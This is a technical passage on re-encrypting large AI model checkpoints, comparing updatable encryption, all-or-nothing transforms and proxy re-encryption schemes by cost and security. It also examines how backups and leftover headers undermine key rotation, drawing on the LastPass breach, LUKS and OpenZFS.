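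Ordinary AES does not allow this. To move a file encrypted with AES-GCM to a new key, the host would need the XOR of the old and new keystreams. That value is 14 TB long and can't be shortened, because two AES keystreams have no useful relationship.

### Moving a block with a short token

A different kind of function makes a short token possible. A pseudorandom function F(k, x) turns a key k and a position x into a number that looks random to anyone without the key. It is key-homomorphic if adding the outputs for two keys gives the output for the sum of the keys:

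F(k₁, x) + F(k₂, x) = F(k₁ + k₂, x)

The developer encrypts the block m at position x as c = m + F(k, x). To move to a new key k′, it sends the host the token k′ − k. The host computes F(k′ − k, x) for every position and adds it to the block there:

c + F(k′ − k, x) = m + F(k, x) + F(k′ − k, x) = m + F(k′, x)

The result is the same block encrypted under k′. A toy function with this property multiplies the key by a public number for each position, modulo 101. Suppose the public numbers are 7 for block 1 and 30 for block 2, the old key is 12 and the new key is 50. The token is then 50 − 12 = 38.

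| | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain block | 25 | 60 |
| Encrypted under 12 | 25 + 84 = 8 | 60 + 57 = 16 |
| After the host adds F(38, x) | 8 + 64 = 72 | 16 + 29 = 45 |
| Encrypted afresh under 50 | 25 + 47 = 72 | 60 + 86 = 45 |

The host sees 8, 16 and 38, but neither key. The toy function is insecure, because anyone who knows one plain block can subtract it and divide to find the key. There are two practical replacements:

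- ReCrypt, the scheme by Everspaugh and colleagues mentioned earlier, turns the position into a point on an elliptic curve and raises it to the power of the key. This gives the identity above because exponents add. As with ElGamal, a large quantum computer could break it.
- The lattice scheme by Boneh and colleagues keeps the multiplication but uses long polynomials instead of single numbers, and adds a small random error to every result. The errors hide the key, and no efficient attack is known even for quantum computers.

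In the lattice scheme, the identity holds only approximately, because errors add up with each update, so the software pads each block to leave room for them. In the version that performed best overall, each 60-bit block has 44 bits of data and 16 bits of padding, which makes the file 36% larger.

Boneh and colleagues also point out a limit on the speed of such schemes. Any key-homomorphic pseudorandom function lets two parties agree on a secret over a public channel, which is a task for public-key cryptography. These functions are therefore unlikely to run faster than public-key methods, which are far slower than AES.

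### One token for each file, or one for all

Some schemes, called ciphertext-dependent, need a separate token for every file. The developer downloads each file's header, recovers the old key material from it and makes a token that includes a new header. The developer must keep the old and new wrapping keys until it has processed the last header, and the host must match each token to its file, because applying the wrong token would ruin the file.

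In a ciphertext-independent scheme, one token updates every file under the same key. The developer can make the token without any headers and then erase the old key immediately. SHINE (Boyd, Davies, Gjøsteen and Jiang) is one such scheme, and its updates take one exponentiation per block. *QUICKeR* (Lim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) reports a measured time of 0.144 seconds for SHINE to update 10 KB on a small rented machine. At that rate, 14 TB would take 6.4 years.

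A single token for everything is attractive to a company with billions of small records. An AI developer with a thousand checkpoints, each with a header of about 100 bytes, would save only a 100 kB download, which is little reason to accept so much overhead.

### What an update should achieve

Post-compromise security means that a system becomes secure again after someone has stolen its keys. Gloudemans and colleagues say the thief should lose access after the next key change, as long as the thief does not also observe that change. Everspaugh and colleagues similarly require that an attacker who has an old encrypted file and its key should learn nothing that helps with the updated version. Rewrapping fails this test because both versions use the same data key.

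The test covers only the new version. As *Revisiting Updatable Encryption* notes, the usual security definitions leave old ciphertexts at risk, so the host still has to discard them.

A rotation without post-compromise security can be worse than no rotation, because people expect the old key to be useless afterward and guard it less carefully. If a thief can still use the old key to get the current one, the rotation has made theft easier.

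A very light one-token scheme from Everspaugh and colleagues illustrates the danger, and they show that it is weaker than their main schemes. The header is the XOR of the wrapping key and the file's data key, and the token is the XOR of the old and new wrapping keys. A thief who finds a retired wrapping key and an old header made with it can XOR the two to get the file's data key, which never changes. XORing the data key with the file's current header then gives the current wrapping key, which unlocks every other file in the system.

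In the better schemes, however, the token can undo the update. In the toy example, a thief who stole the old key, 12, and later obtains the token, 38, can add them to get the new key, 50. Lim and colleagues found that all four schemes they compared, including ReCrypt, SHINE and the lattice scheme, have this weakness. They advise deleting each token from the host as soon as the update finishes. The plain method has no token, which is a reason to prefer it wherever a trusted machine is available.

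### Adding a layer at each update

Nested encryption, the other scheme by Boneh and colleagues, needs no special mathematics. At each update, the developer sends the host a fresh key, and the host uses it to add another layer of AES encryption to the file. To read the file, the developer removes the layers one by one.

Gloudemans and colleagues use a version of this in their storage system, Akeso. The header holds a list of keys, one for each layer, and the wrapping key encrypts the list. For an update, a trusted program opens each header, adds the new layer key and re-encrypts the list under a new wrapping key. It then sends the layer key to ordinary programs at the cloud provider, which encrypt the files.

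A thief who has the original data key cannot read the updated file without the new layer key. The host has that layer key but not the original data key. If the two cooperate, they can remove every layer, and so can one person who has broken into both places. So after a data key has leaked, the token is as sensitive as the data key used to be.

This scheme may interest an AI developer even for files on its own machines. The storage servers can add a layer without holding the decrypted weights or the old data key in memory, so an attacker who controls one of them during the update does not automatically get the model. Only the headers need to be processed on a trusted machine, and they are small enough for an HSM that can run custom code.

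### What the schemes cost for 14 TB

Boneh and colleagues compared their lattice scheme with ReCrypt and nested AES on one core of a 3.8 GHz AMD processor, using messages of 4, 32 and 100 KB. The speeds below are for 100 KB messages, and the times depend on those speeds holding for much larger files.

| Scheme | Re-encryption speed | 14 TB checkpoint | 2 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCrypt | 0.14 MB/s | 3.2 years | 165 days |
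| Lattice scheme | 79.6 MB/s | 49 hours | 7 hours |
| Nested AES, up to 128 updates | 3,766 MB/s | 62 minutes | 9 minutes |

Everspaugh and colleagues had measured ReCrypt at a similar 116 kB/s and recommended it only for short plaintexts. The work parallelizes well, so 1,000 cores could update one checkpoint with ReCrypt in 28 hours. A thousand checkpoints would still take more than 3,000 core-years.

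The assumption about larger files seems sound for nested AES and the lattice scheme. Lim and colleagues tested messages of up to 10 MB on a different machine, and their times correspond to 2,900 MB/s for nested AES and 62 MB/s for the lattice scheme. They reported no results for ReCrypt or SHINE at 100 KB or more because neither scaled efficiently to those sizes.

The three schemes also make files larger. ReCrypt adds 3%, or 0.4 TB for the example checkpoint, and the lattice scheme adds 36%, or 5 TB. Boneh and colleagues report 19% for nested AES with room for 128 updates, but the percentage depends on message size. Each message needs 32 extra bytes plus 48 for every possible update, about 6 kB in total, which is 19% of a 32 KB message but 0.01% of a 64 MiB one. With 64 MiB chunks, the checkpoint would grow by 1.3 GB.

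Small messages would also increase the storage needed for headers. Splitting the checkpoint into 100 KB messages would produce 140 million of them, and their 116-byte headers would total 16 GB. With 64 MiB chunks, the headers would total 24 MB.

The main drawback of nested AES is slower reading, because decryption has to remove every layer. In Boneh and colleagues' tests, decryption took longer with nested AES than with the lattice scheme after about 50 updates. Gloudemans and colleagues timed the decryption of 100 MB files on a cloud machine, and the last column applies their speeds to the example checkpoint.

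| Layers | Time for 100 MB | Time for 14 TB on the same machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 seconds | 3.5 hours |
| 10 | 0.31 seconds | 12 hours |
| 50 | 1.25 seconds | 2 days |
| 100 | 2.01 seconds | 3.3 days |

Many machines can share this work, but they have to repeat it every time someone loads the checkpoint, which matters a great deal for a model in daily use but little for an archive.

The developer also sets a limit on the number of updates when first encrypting the file. Lim and colleagues allow 64 and then re-encrypt the file in the plain way, which resets the count. The lattice scheme has a limit too, because its padding can absorb only a certain amount of error. The padding in the benchmark was enough for about 128 updates.

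For files that need 10 or 20 updates in their lifetime, such as one a year for two decades, Boneh and colleagues recommend nested AES. For more frequent updates, they recommend the lattice scheme unless a file's age is sensitive, as with birth records or dating profiles. With that scheme, an attacker who can submit altered files for decryption can estimate how often the host has updated the original. A checkpoint's age is rarely secret, and a host that has stored the checkpoint from the start already knows it. An archived checkpoint will probably need few updates in any case, so nested AES fits it best.

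Nested AES takes about as much processor time as the plain method's encryption pass, but it avoids moving the file to a trusted machine and decrypting it there. If a developer already has a trusted machine next to the storage, nested AES saves only the decryption, while making reads slower and adding a token that the developer must protect.

### Newer schemes

Nested AES has weaker security guarantees than the best public-key schemes. *PRGUE Schemes* (Andreeva and Weninger, 2025) showed that symmetric encryption alone can provide strong guarantees. Boyd and colleagues had suggested that these inherently require public-key methods. The paper's two schemes combine ordinary authenticated encryption with streams of pseudorandom numbers, which mask the data much as a one-time pad does.

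PUE-List encrypts up to 600 times faster than public-key schemes with similar guarantees, and is about as efficient as nested AES. PUE-One is less secure than PUE-List but still much more secure than nested AES, and its decryption time does not grow with the number of updates. Andreeva and Weninger report that it decrypts 24 times faster than all earlier updatable schemes. PUE-One therefore avoids the main drawback of nested AES for checkpoints that a developer loads often. Both schemes are new, and a developer would want to see independent implementations before trusting them with its only copy of a model.

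Other researchers are looking for public-key schemes that resist quantum computers. *Compact, Efficient and CCA-Secure Updatable Encryption from Isogenies* (Leroux and Roméas, 2025) describes one that is compact by the standards of that field. It turns a 28-byte message into 480 bytes and takes at least 45 milliseconds to update it. The 14 TB example checkpoint would grow to 240 TB, and one update would take about 700 years on one core. Leroux and Roméas revised the paper in September 2026 to correct errors in the security proof and take account of new attacks. Schemes of this kind are for very short data. AES already resists quantum computers, so nested AES and the schemes of Andreeva and Weninger are better suited to large files.

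### Keeping a checkpoint readable during the change

Re-encrypting an archive can take days, and people may need a checkpoint in that time. If a machine fetches the old header just before the switch and the new file just after it, decryption fails. When re-encryption finishes, it may also overwrite a new version that a program saved in the meantime.

QUICKeR, the system by Lim and colleagues, prevents both errors. During an update round, the HSM keeps the old and new wrapping keys, and each stored file has a version number and a label identifying its wrapping key. When an update is ready, the database replaces the file, header and label in one step, but only if the version number has not changed since the update began. Otherwise the update starts again. The HSM destroys the old wrapping key after the last file has moved to the new one.

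Lim and colleagues also measured how much updates slow down ordinary reading and writing. When network bandwidth was scarce, the plain method left less of it for other users, while nested AES used hardly any. When processor time was scarce, both methods caused a steep slowdown, because moving a lot of data over a network also uses the processor. Checkpoints rarely change once written, so a developer can use a simpler rule than QUICKeR's. The developer can build the new file next to the old one, switch the header when the check succeeds, and erase the old file after the last reader has finished.

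Akeso is designed more for speed, and re-encrypts a 10 GB collection 2.5 times faster than downloading and re-encrypting each file. With 2 MB files, it still processes only about 0.02 GB/s, while Gloudemans and colleagues found that an attacker in the same region could download the collection at nearly 0.15 GB/s. At those rates, an attacker could download 14 TB in 26 hours, but re-encrypting it would take eight days. Akeso spends much of its time starting a program for each file, so it runs faster with larger files. Re-encrypting 1 GB took 99 seconds as 1 MB files and 7 seconds as 16 MB files. A developer that expects an attacker to download checkpoints during the update should store them in large chunks and block downloads before starting.

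### Rewriting only part of the file

All these methods process every byte of the checkpoint. An approach that takes less work is to make the whole file depend on each small part, so that re-encrypting one part makes the rest unreadable. Cryptographers call such a transformation all-or-nothing.

*Mix&Slice* (Bacis, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, 2016) presents an all-or-nothing transform designed to keep out people who once had the key. Earlier transforms failed to do this because a former user could keep the short key hidden inside the transformed file and read most of the data even with a part missing. Mix&Slice instead uses repeated rounds of AES to make the parts of the data depend on one another, and no intermediate result is smaller than the data.

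AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, or four 4-byte pieces. With 16 pieces, numbered 0 to 15, the first round encrypts pieces 0 to 3 together, then 4 to 7, 8 to 11 and 12 to 15. The second round takes one piece from each group, encrypting pieces 0, 4, 8 and 12 together, then 1, 5, 9 and 13, and so on. After this round, every piece depends on all 16. Each further round multiplies the number of connected pieces by four, so five rounds connect all 1,024 pieces of a 4 KiB block.

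The software then sorts the file into 1,024 fragments. The first fragment holds the first piece of every block, the second holds the second piece of every block, and so on. For the 14 TB checkpoint, each fragment is 13.7 GB. To revoke someone's access, the developer picks a fragment at random, encrypts it under a new key and overwrites the old version. Anyone without the new key is missing one piece of every block and cannot decrypt any block. Over a 10 Gbit/s connection, transferring the fragment takes 11 seconds each way.

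An attacker can try to guess the missing pieces. An ordinary computer can try all 2³² possible values of a 4-byte piece, and finding the right one reveals one block of about 2,000 weights. The checkpoint has 3.4 billion blocks, so recovering all of it takes about 2⁶⁴ guesses. That is a lot of computation, but arguably too little protection for an asset that state-backed attackers want. With 8-byte pieces, each block takes up to 2⁶⁴ guesses, but the scheme needs nine rounds of AES instead of five.

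The extra rounds also slow every read of the file. On a four-core desktop computer, Bacis and colleagues decrypted 2.5 GB/s with five rounds. At that rate, 14 TB would take 93 minutes. The file must have this structure from the start, so a developer with ordinary AES-GCM checkpoints would first have to re-encrypt them fully.

Mix&Slice assumes that the person losing access kept the key but not the file. This could be a departing employee who copied a data key and can still reach the storage. Bacis and colleagues also consider someone who stored some of the fragments while they were still readable. That person can fetch the rest later and read the whole file, unless the developer has re-encrypted a fragment they did not store. If they stored half of the fragments, they have a 50% chance of reading everything after the developer re-encrypts one fragment, and a 0.1% chance after ten.

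Bacis and colleagues argue that someone willing to store that much would have kept the decrypted file instead. This is even more likely with model weights, because a usable compressed copy can be much smaller than the checkpoint. But a thief without access to the decrypted weights may have copied most of the encrypted file before the developer noticed. If this thief has the old key and 90% of the fragments, they have a 90% chance of recovering the whole checkpoint after the developer re-encrypts a single fragment. To reduce that to 1%, the developer would have to re-encrypt 44 fragments, about 600 GB. Full re-encryption would leave the thief with only the part already copied.

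## What can proxy re-encryption do for a checkpoint?

Sometimes a developer wants to give another site an existing data key without exposing it on the way. Suppose site A trains a model and encrypts the checkpoint's data key to its own public key, so that only site A's private key opens the header. A storage host keeps the header and the 14 TB file. Two years later, site B needs the checkpoint for testing. Anyone with site A's private key could rewrap the data key for site B, but that private key opens every header in the archive, so the developer may prefer to keep it offline in a safe.

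In proxy re-encryption, site A uses its private key once to make a re-encryption key for site B, and gives the re-encryption key to a proxy, such as the storage host. The proxy can then turn any header for site A into one for site B without learning the data key or either site's private key.

### The 1998 scheme

The idea comes from Blaze, Bleumer and Strauss, in *Divertible Protocols and Atomic Proxy Cryptography*, published in 1998. Their scheme is a variant of ElGamal, the public-key method described earlier. Site A has a private key a and publishes gᵃ, where g is a public number and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. To encrypt a data key m for site A, the sender draws a random number k and writes this header:

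(m·gᵏ, gᵃᵏ)

Site A raises the second number to the power 1/a, which gives gᵏ, and divides the first number by it to get m. Only the second number depends on the recipient, so the proxy has to replace a with site B's private key, b, in that exponent. The re-encryption key is b/a:

(gᵃᵏ)^(b/a) = gᵇᵏ

The earlier toy values, g = 64 and p = 607, work here too, with exponents modulo 101. Suppose site A's private key is 5, site B's is 12, the data key is 25 and the random number is 7. The re-encryption key is 12/5 = 63, because 5 × 63 = 315 = 12 (mod 101).

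| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Header for site A | 25 × 64⁷ = 517 | 64³⁵ = 7 |
| After the proxy's step | 517 | 7⁶³ = 198 |
| Header written directly for site B | 517 | 64⁸⁴ = 198 |

Site B raises 198 to the power 1/12 (59 modulo 101), gets 482, and divides 517 by 482 to recover 25.

Blaze and colleagues proved that even for an outsider who sees the re-encryption keys, recovering the message is at least as hard as the Diffie-Hellman problem, which is closely related to the discrete logarithm. But either site can compute the other's private key if it learns the re-encryption key, 63. For example, site B can divide its own private key, 12, by 63 to get site A's, which is 5. The proxy can also do more than either site may have intended. It can invert 63 to convert headers from B to A, and it can multiply a key for A to B by a key for B to C to get one for A to C.

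Such a two-way scheme suits only sites that trust each other completely. Blaze (1997) announced an early version in *Proxy Cryptography draft available* and asked whether anyone could find "any real practical application" for two-way schemes. The 1998 paper left open whether a secure one-way scheme existed.

Blaze and colleagues suggested a use that resembles key rotation. An owner creates a new key pair and a re-encryption key from the old pair to the new one, then destroys the old private key. Old headers stay readable through the proxy, even on disks that nobody has updated. This is convenient, but it is dangerous if the owner is changing keys because someone stole the old one. A thief who has the old key, 5, and also obtains the re-encryption key, 63, can multiply them to get the new key, 12.

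### Delegating in one direction

Ateniese, Fu and colleagues (2006), in *Improved Proxy Re-encryption Schemes with Applications to Secure Distributed Storage*, built a one-way scheme from a pairing. This is a function e, available on certain elliptic curves, that multiplies two hidden exponents:

e(gˣ, gʸ) = Zˣʸ, where Z = e(g, g)

Site A has the private key a and publishes Zᵃ. Site B has the private key b and publishes gᵇ. The scheme then works as follows:

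1. The sender draws a random k and writes the header (gᵏ, m·Zᵃᵏ).
2. Site A raises site B's public value to the power a. The result, gᵃᵇ, is the re-encryption key.
3. The proxy computes e(gᵏ, gᵃᵇ) = Zᵃᵇᵏ and puts it in place of gᵏ.
4. Site B raises Zᵃᵇᵏ to the power 1/b, which gives Zᵃᵏ, and divides m·Zᵃᵏ by it.

Site A needs only site B's public key to give site B access, so site B does not have to cooperate or be online. In the full scheme, each site has two private numbers, one for its own headers and one for accepting access from others. Site B can therefore accept access to site A's checkpoints without giving site A or the proxy access to its own.

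If site B obtains the re-encryption key from the proxy, it can raise gᵃᵇ to the power 1/b and get gᵃ. Site B can use gᵃ to open every header of the form above, but gᵃ does not reveal a. Site A can therefore write the headers of its most sensitive checkpoints in a second form, (Zᵃᵏ, m·Zᵏ), which can be opened only with a and which no proxy can convert.

For all other headers, only the proxy limits site B to particular checkpoints, so a developer that wants to release one checkpoint and not the other 999 has to rely on the proxy to refuse the rest. Site B could also pass gᵃ to someone else, who could then open headers without help from site B or the proxy. Ateniese and colleagues knew of no scheme that prevented this and considered finding one the main open problem in the field.

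### Only the header changes

Ateniese and colleagues tested their scheme in an encrypted file system. Each file has its own AES key, stored in a "lockbox", their equivalent of a header. A server holds the re-encryption keys and converts lockboxes for users who ask. The owner keeps the master private key offline and needs it only to add users. A lockbox is several hundred bits long, and the server never handles the encrypted file.

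Reading 1,000 small files took 44 seconds longer with the proxy than without it. The extra time covered 1,011 conversions at about 43 milliseconds each: 27 for the proxy's computation, 13 for the network and 3 for the user to open the result. On that 2006 hardware, a checkpoint with a single data key would need one conversion, which would take 43 milliseconds. A checkpoint with a separate key for each 64 MiB chunk would need 208,617 conversions, which would take 2.5 hours if they ran one after another. The developer can avoid this by encrypting all the chunk keys under one key and having the proxy convert only that key.

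Converting the file itself would be impractical. If the developer encrypted all 14 TB with proxy re-encryption, in 16-byte pieces the size of the test's AES keys, that server would take about 740 years to convert them.

Site B receives the same data key that site A has always used. Proxy re-encryption therefore grants access without replacing the data key, so it does not help after that key has leaked. Updatable encryption, by contrast, changes the key that encrypts the file.

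### Taking access away again

To withdraw site B's access, the developer tells the proxy to delete its re-encryption key. Site A cannot check that the proxy has done so or that no backup of the key exists. Even an honest deletion affects only headers that the proxy has not yet converted. Site B keeps any data key it has already opened, and if it ever obtained gᵃ, it can still open site A's headers without the proxy.

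The pairing scheme also has a version for limited periods. A trusted server publishes a new random number for each period, and the headers written in that period depend on it. A re-encryption key for March converts only headers written in March. The key still works on those headers in later years, so it limits which checkpoints site B can open but not how long site B can open them.

If the developer doubts that the proxy deleted the key, site A needs a new key pair and has to rewrap its headers and make sure no old headers survive. Checkpoints whose data keys site B has already seen need full re-encryption.

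### Splitting the proxy

A developer can reduce its dependence on one proxy by dividing the re-encryption key among several. In *NuCypher KMS* (2017), Egorov, Wilkison and Nuñez described a key management service that could spread re-encryption over several nodes to split trust between them. Nuñez then designed Umbral for this service. Umbral, which is specified in NuCypher's *umbral-doc*, combines the 1998 scheme with Shamir's secret sharing.

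For a 3-of-5 split, site A computes a number d from site B's public key and a fresh random value. Site B can compute the same d from its own private key. Site A then draws a random polynomial whose value at zero is a/d and gives each of five proxies one point on it as its share. A proxy converts a header by raising the header's numbers to the power of its share. Site B combines three of the replies with Lagrange weights, much as the machine did with the jointly opened ElGamal headers, and raises the result to the power d. This cancels the division by d and leaves the header's numbers raised to the power a, from which site B derives the data key.

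Each proxy also attaches a proof that it used the right share, so site B can tell which proxy sent a wrong reply. An Umbral header is about 98 bytes and each reply is about 360 bytes with its proof, so site B receives roughly 1.1 kB regardless of the checkpoint's size.

Collusion is harder in Umbral than in the pairing scheme, but it does more damage. Three proxies can rebuild a/d from their shares, and site B can then multiply it by d to get a.

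| Scheme | What site A needs from site B | What site B and the proxy can compute together |
|---|---|---|
| Blaze and colleagues | Cooperation, because b/a depends on both private keys | Site A's private key |
| Ateniese and colleagues | A public key | gᵃ, which opens every convertible header |
| Umbral, 3-of-5 | A public key | Site A's private key, if three proxies take part |

Withdrawing access no longer depends on one party, but it requires at least three of the five proxies to delete their shares. As with keyholders, the split adds little protection if the same administrators run all five machines.

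Umbral's code no longer has a maintainer. NuCypher is no longer active and will not provide fixes, according to *pyUmbral*, its page for the reference implementation. Threshold Network stopped paying rewards for a proxy re-encryption application after TACo, another access-control service, superseded it. According to NuCypher's page, the World Ethical Data Forum was expected to relaunch TACo in the second half of 2026. A developer could still use Umbral, but would have to audit and maintain the code.

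### Headers that a quantum computer could open

All the schemes described so far depend on the discrete logarithm problem being hard. Their headers, like ordinary ElGamal headers, are therefore exposed to an attacker who copies them now and waits for a large quantum computer to decrypt them ("harvest now, decrypt later"). Proxy re-encryption gives attackers more chances to copy headers because they travel to the proxy and then to the recipient.

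Most quantum-resistant proxy re-encryption schemes use lattice-based encryption, which hides a message by adding small random errors. Converting a header carries its old error into the new header. A recipient who sees headers before and after conversion can recover these errors and, with enough examples from ordinary, permitted conversions, solve a system of linear equations for the owner's private key. A 2019 analysis found that this attack worked against all earlier schemes based on ring learning with errors, a common type of lattice problem. The usual defence, noise flooding, adds a much larger random error during conversion to mask the old one, but this makes headers bigger.

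In *HRA-Secure Homomorphic Lattice-Based Proxy Re-Encryption with Tight Security* (2025), Cohen, Cousins and colleagues worked out how much flooding is enough. They released an implementation and used it to pass an AES key from one party to the next. A single conversion took about 2 milliseconds on a desktop computer. With settings that allow 13 conversions in a row, a fresh header was 6.5 MB. The time per conversion fell from 103 milliseconds for the first to 32 milliseconds for the last, because the header shrinks at each step.

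Even a 6.5 MB header is less than a millionth the size of the example checkpoint. But one for every 64 MiB chunk would add up to 1.4 TB, which is another reason to let the proxy convert only one key. The scheme is fast enough, but its newness is a concern because Cohen and colleagues also broke another scheme from 2019 whose designers had claimed that it resisted the same attack without flooding.

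Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Hop HRA-Secure Owner-Encrypted Lattice-Based Proxy Re-Encryption…*, try to shrink the header by avoiding flooding. They have the owner encrypt with its private key instead of letting anyone encrypt with the public one. Their scheme allows one conversion, which is enough for a transfer from site A to site B. However, an AI developer would have to make site A's private key available whenever the training cluster writes a header, so the key could not stay in a safe. The preprint appeared in May 2026, and a revision in June changed both the construction and the proof.

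Jana, Dutta and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Communication and Storage-Friendly Bidirectional Multi-hop CPA Secure Proxy Re-encryption…*, use maps between elliptic curves instead of lattices, but their scheme works in both directions, like the one from 1998. *Threshold Full-Grained Proxy Re-Encryption for All Circuits of Polynomial Sizes* describes a lattice scheme that splits the power to convert ciphertexts among N proxies, any t of which can together perform the conversion.

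A developer that wants to split the private key itself, so that several keyholders open a header together, could also use a lattice-based scheme. *IND-CCA Lattice Threshold KEM under 30 KiB* (2026) reduces the size of such a header from 540 KiB to just under 30 KiB. Using this scheme would avoid the quantum weakness of the jointly opened ElGamal headers described earlier.

### When is a proxy worth having?

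The obvious alternative is an HSM that holds site A's private key, decrypts the header internally and encrypts the data key for site B. It can use standard methods, including ML-KEM, which is quantum-resistant and produces 1.6 kB headers. It can also log each request and reject those for unapproved checkpoints. To withdraw access, the developer changes a setting on its own device and does not have to trust a host to delete anything.

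The HSM can open every header. An attacker who gains control of its functions could have it rewrap the whole archive to a key of the attacker's choice, unless the HSM accepts only a fixed list of recipients. An attacker who breaks into a proxy can convert headers only for sites that already have a re-encryption key, and still needs one of those sites' private keys to read anything.

If the developer knows the recipients in advance, it needs neither. The training cluster can write one header for each site's public key when it saves the checkpoint, which adds a kilobyte or two per site. If a site joins later, the developer can take the private key out of the safe once and rewrap the headers that site needs.

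Published applications of proxy re-encryption include encrypted file systems, 5G networks and data sharing over blockchains. It is unclear whether any AI company uses it for model weights, since developers disclose little about how they manage keys.

A proxy is probably most useful when a developer archives its checkpoints on a cloud host, keeps the private key offline, and has outside testers who often need individual checkpoints at short notice. A developer that shares only a few checkpoints a year can take the key out of offline storage each time.

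## Do old copies and backups undo a rotation?

Every change described so far alters only the copies the developer knows about. A backup tape, a storage snapshot or a disk at another site keeps the file, header or share as it was when someone made the copy. A thief needs both an encrypted file and a key that opens it, so whether such a copy undoes a rotation depends on which of these the thief already has.

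### One forgotten tape and four thefts

Suppose an administrator backs up the example checkpoint in the first year. The encrypted 14 TB file and its 60-byte header fit on one hand-sized LTO-9 tape cartridge, which holds 18 TB. The tape goes to a storage company, the administrator leaves, and nobody records the tape in the developer's inventory.

Rewrapping does not make a stolen tape safe, even if the thief has no key yet. The old wrapping key still opens the header on the tape. The new header contains the same data key, so the thief could also decrypt the tape with the new header and the new wrapping key. The thief can wait years to steal either the old key or the new key and header.

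Full re-encryption can make the stolen file permanently unreadable, because the developer no longer needs the old data key and can destroy the copies within reach. The copy in the tape's header is out of reach, so the developer must also destroy the wrapping key that decrypts it, after re-encrypting the other 999 checkpoints' headers under a new wrapping key. If the old wrapping key was split 3-of-5, the developer must destroy enough shares that fewer than three remain from any one epoch. The whole process takes 28 TB of file traffic and about 120 kB of header traffic. Afterwards, nobody can read the tape without breaking AES-256, whether or not the developer knows the tape exists.

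The situation is reversed if the thief has only the data key, perhaps copied from the memory of a machine that was loading the model. Rewrapping doesn't help. Re-encryption protects the new file, but the stolen key still decrypts the tape, so the developer has to find and destroy every old encrypted copy, including partial ones such as the optimizer state alone. If the thief finds the tape first, re-encryption will not have protected the model from that thief.

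Rewrapping does not stop a thief who has only the old wrapping key, because that key still opens the old header on the tape. If the thief has both the tape and its data key, or has copied the decrypted weights, no rotation can protect that checkpoint, though the developer can still protect others.

| What the thief has | Rewrapping | Full re-encryption | What the developer must also destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
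| Old encrypted file | Leaves it open to any later key theft | Can close it for good | Every copy of the old data key, and the wrapping keys for any headers that contain it |
| Old wrapping key | Enough | Not needed | Every old header |
| Old data key | No help | Protects the new file | Every old encrypted file, backups included |
| Old file and its data key, or the decrypted weights | No help | No help | Nothing would help |

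The developer's search therefore depends on what the thief took. Copies of a 14 TB file are fairly easy to find because they use a lot of storage and appear on storage bills, although neither sign may reveal a tape in a vault. A 32-byte key could be stored anywhere, but a well-designed system keeps it in very few places. A developer that doesn't know what the thief took has to search for both.

### LastPass, where new passwords came too late

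The 2022 breach of LastPass, a password manager, began as the first of these thefts. LastPass keeps each customer's passwords in an encrypted vault. The customer's device derives the vault's 256-bit AES key from a master password that LastPass never receives. By default, the device hashed the password 100,100 times, according to the UK Information Commissioner's Office's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025). This makes each guess about 100,000 times slower, which adds roughly 17 bits to the password's strength.

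According to TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass*, the attacker first obtained encrypted company credentials through a compromised laptop, and later got into the backup database by compromising a senior employee. The ICO found that LastPass had allowed senior staff to use personal devices to open their business accounts, which contained decryption keys for customers' data. LastPass had also let staff link their business and personal accounts under one master password.

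The blockchain analysis company TRM Labs reports in *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach* that the thieves took backups of roughly 30 million password vaults. They could guess master passwords on their own machines for as long as they liked. Some vaults held the private keys to cryptocurrency wallets, and thieves were still emptying wallets in late 2025.

A customer who chose a new LastPass master password in 2023 protected only the vault on LastPass's servers, because the stolen copy still opened with the old password. Moving the cryptocurrency to a new wallet and changing the passwords for other websites did help, because this replaced the secrets in the stolen copy. TRM Labs says the thefts continued partly because many customers never changed their master passwords, but a new master password could not protect a copy that was already stolen.

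TRM Labs traced more than $35 million in stolen cryptocurrency, including $7 million from a wave of thefts in September 2025, and considers this "likely only a fraction" of the total. TechRadar's *Historic LastPass breach enabling cryptocurrency theft, investigation reveals* reports that earlier findings by the wallet company MetaMask suggest losses approaching $100 million. The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283 in November 2025, less than half the £2,696,745 it had proposed in May. The fine covers data on 1,631,410 UK customers.

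Sources disagree about whether the thieves ever got into the vaults. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* reports that the ICO noted the attacker had been unable to decrypt the stored passwords. But Red Sky Alliance's *2025 cryptocurrency theft connected to 2022 LastPass breach* reports that the US Secret Service seized more than $23 million in 2025 and told a court it believed the thieves had decrypted stolen vaults. Agents found no evidence of phishing or malware on the victims' devices. The two accounts can both be right if the thieves found no way around the encryption but guessed weak passwords one vault at a time.

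A checkpoint's data key is random, so nobody can guess it, but if the header depends on a passphrase, an attacker can try to guess that, as with the stolen LastPass vaults. An AI developer is also worse off than LastPass's customers in one way, because stolen weights keep working whatever the developer does. The customers could make a stolen vault worthless by changing the credentials stored in it.

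### Where old headers and keys survive

LUKS, the standard disk encryption format on Linux, works much like the example checkpoint. A random key encrypts the disk, and a header stores that key encrypted with a passphrase. Changing the passphrase is a kind of rewrapping. Administrators often back up the header because damage to it can make the whole disk unreadable.

According to the manual for cryptsetup (2025), the program that manages LUKS, an old backup of the LUKS header and a passphrase from that time still decrypt the disk, even if someone has since changed or removed the passphrase. Overwriting the header is the quickest way to wipe the disk, but it isn't enough if a header backup exists. The owner must also erase every backup, or else overwrite the data itself. The manual describes overwriting the data as less secure, because damaged sectors that the drive has stopped using may still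 hold data that software can't reach.

In OpenZFS, a file system for large storage servers, the old header can survive even if nobody made a backup. The command that changes a user's key rewraps a "master key", which serves as the data key. According to FreeBSD's *zfs-load-key* manual page, the command does not overwrite the previous wrapped copy on disk, so forensic analysis can recover it for an indeterminate time. New files use the same master key, so a thief with the old user key and the leftover copy can also read checkpoints that the developer saved after the change.

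If the master key itself has leaked, FreeBSD's manual recommends erasing the drives, creating a new storage pool and copying the data back. A developer without spare drives can approximate this by copying the data into new datasets and then clearing the free space. Both procedures re-encrypt all the data and destroy the old encrypted data, as required in the third row of the table.

Snapshots, which record a file system at one moment, also preserve old files because the storage keeps every block they refer to. If the developer re-encrypts the checkpoint and deletes the old file, the old 14 TB stays on disk until the last snapshot that includes it is deleted. The developer can notice this because deleting the file frees no space, whereas a surviving 60-byte header is too small to notice that way.

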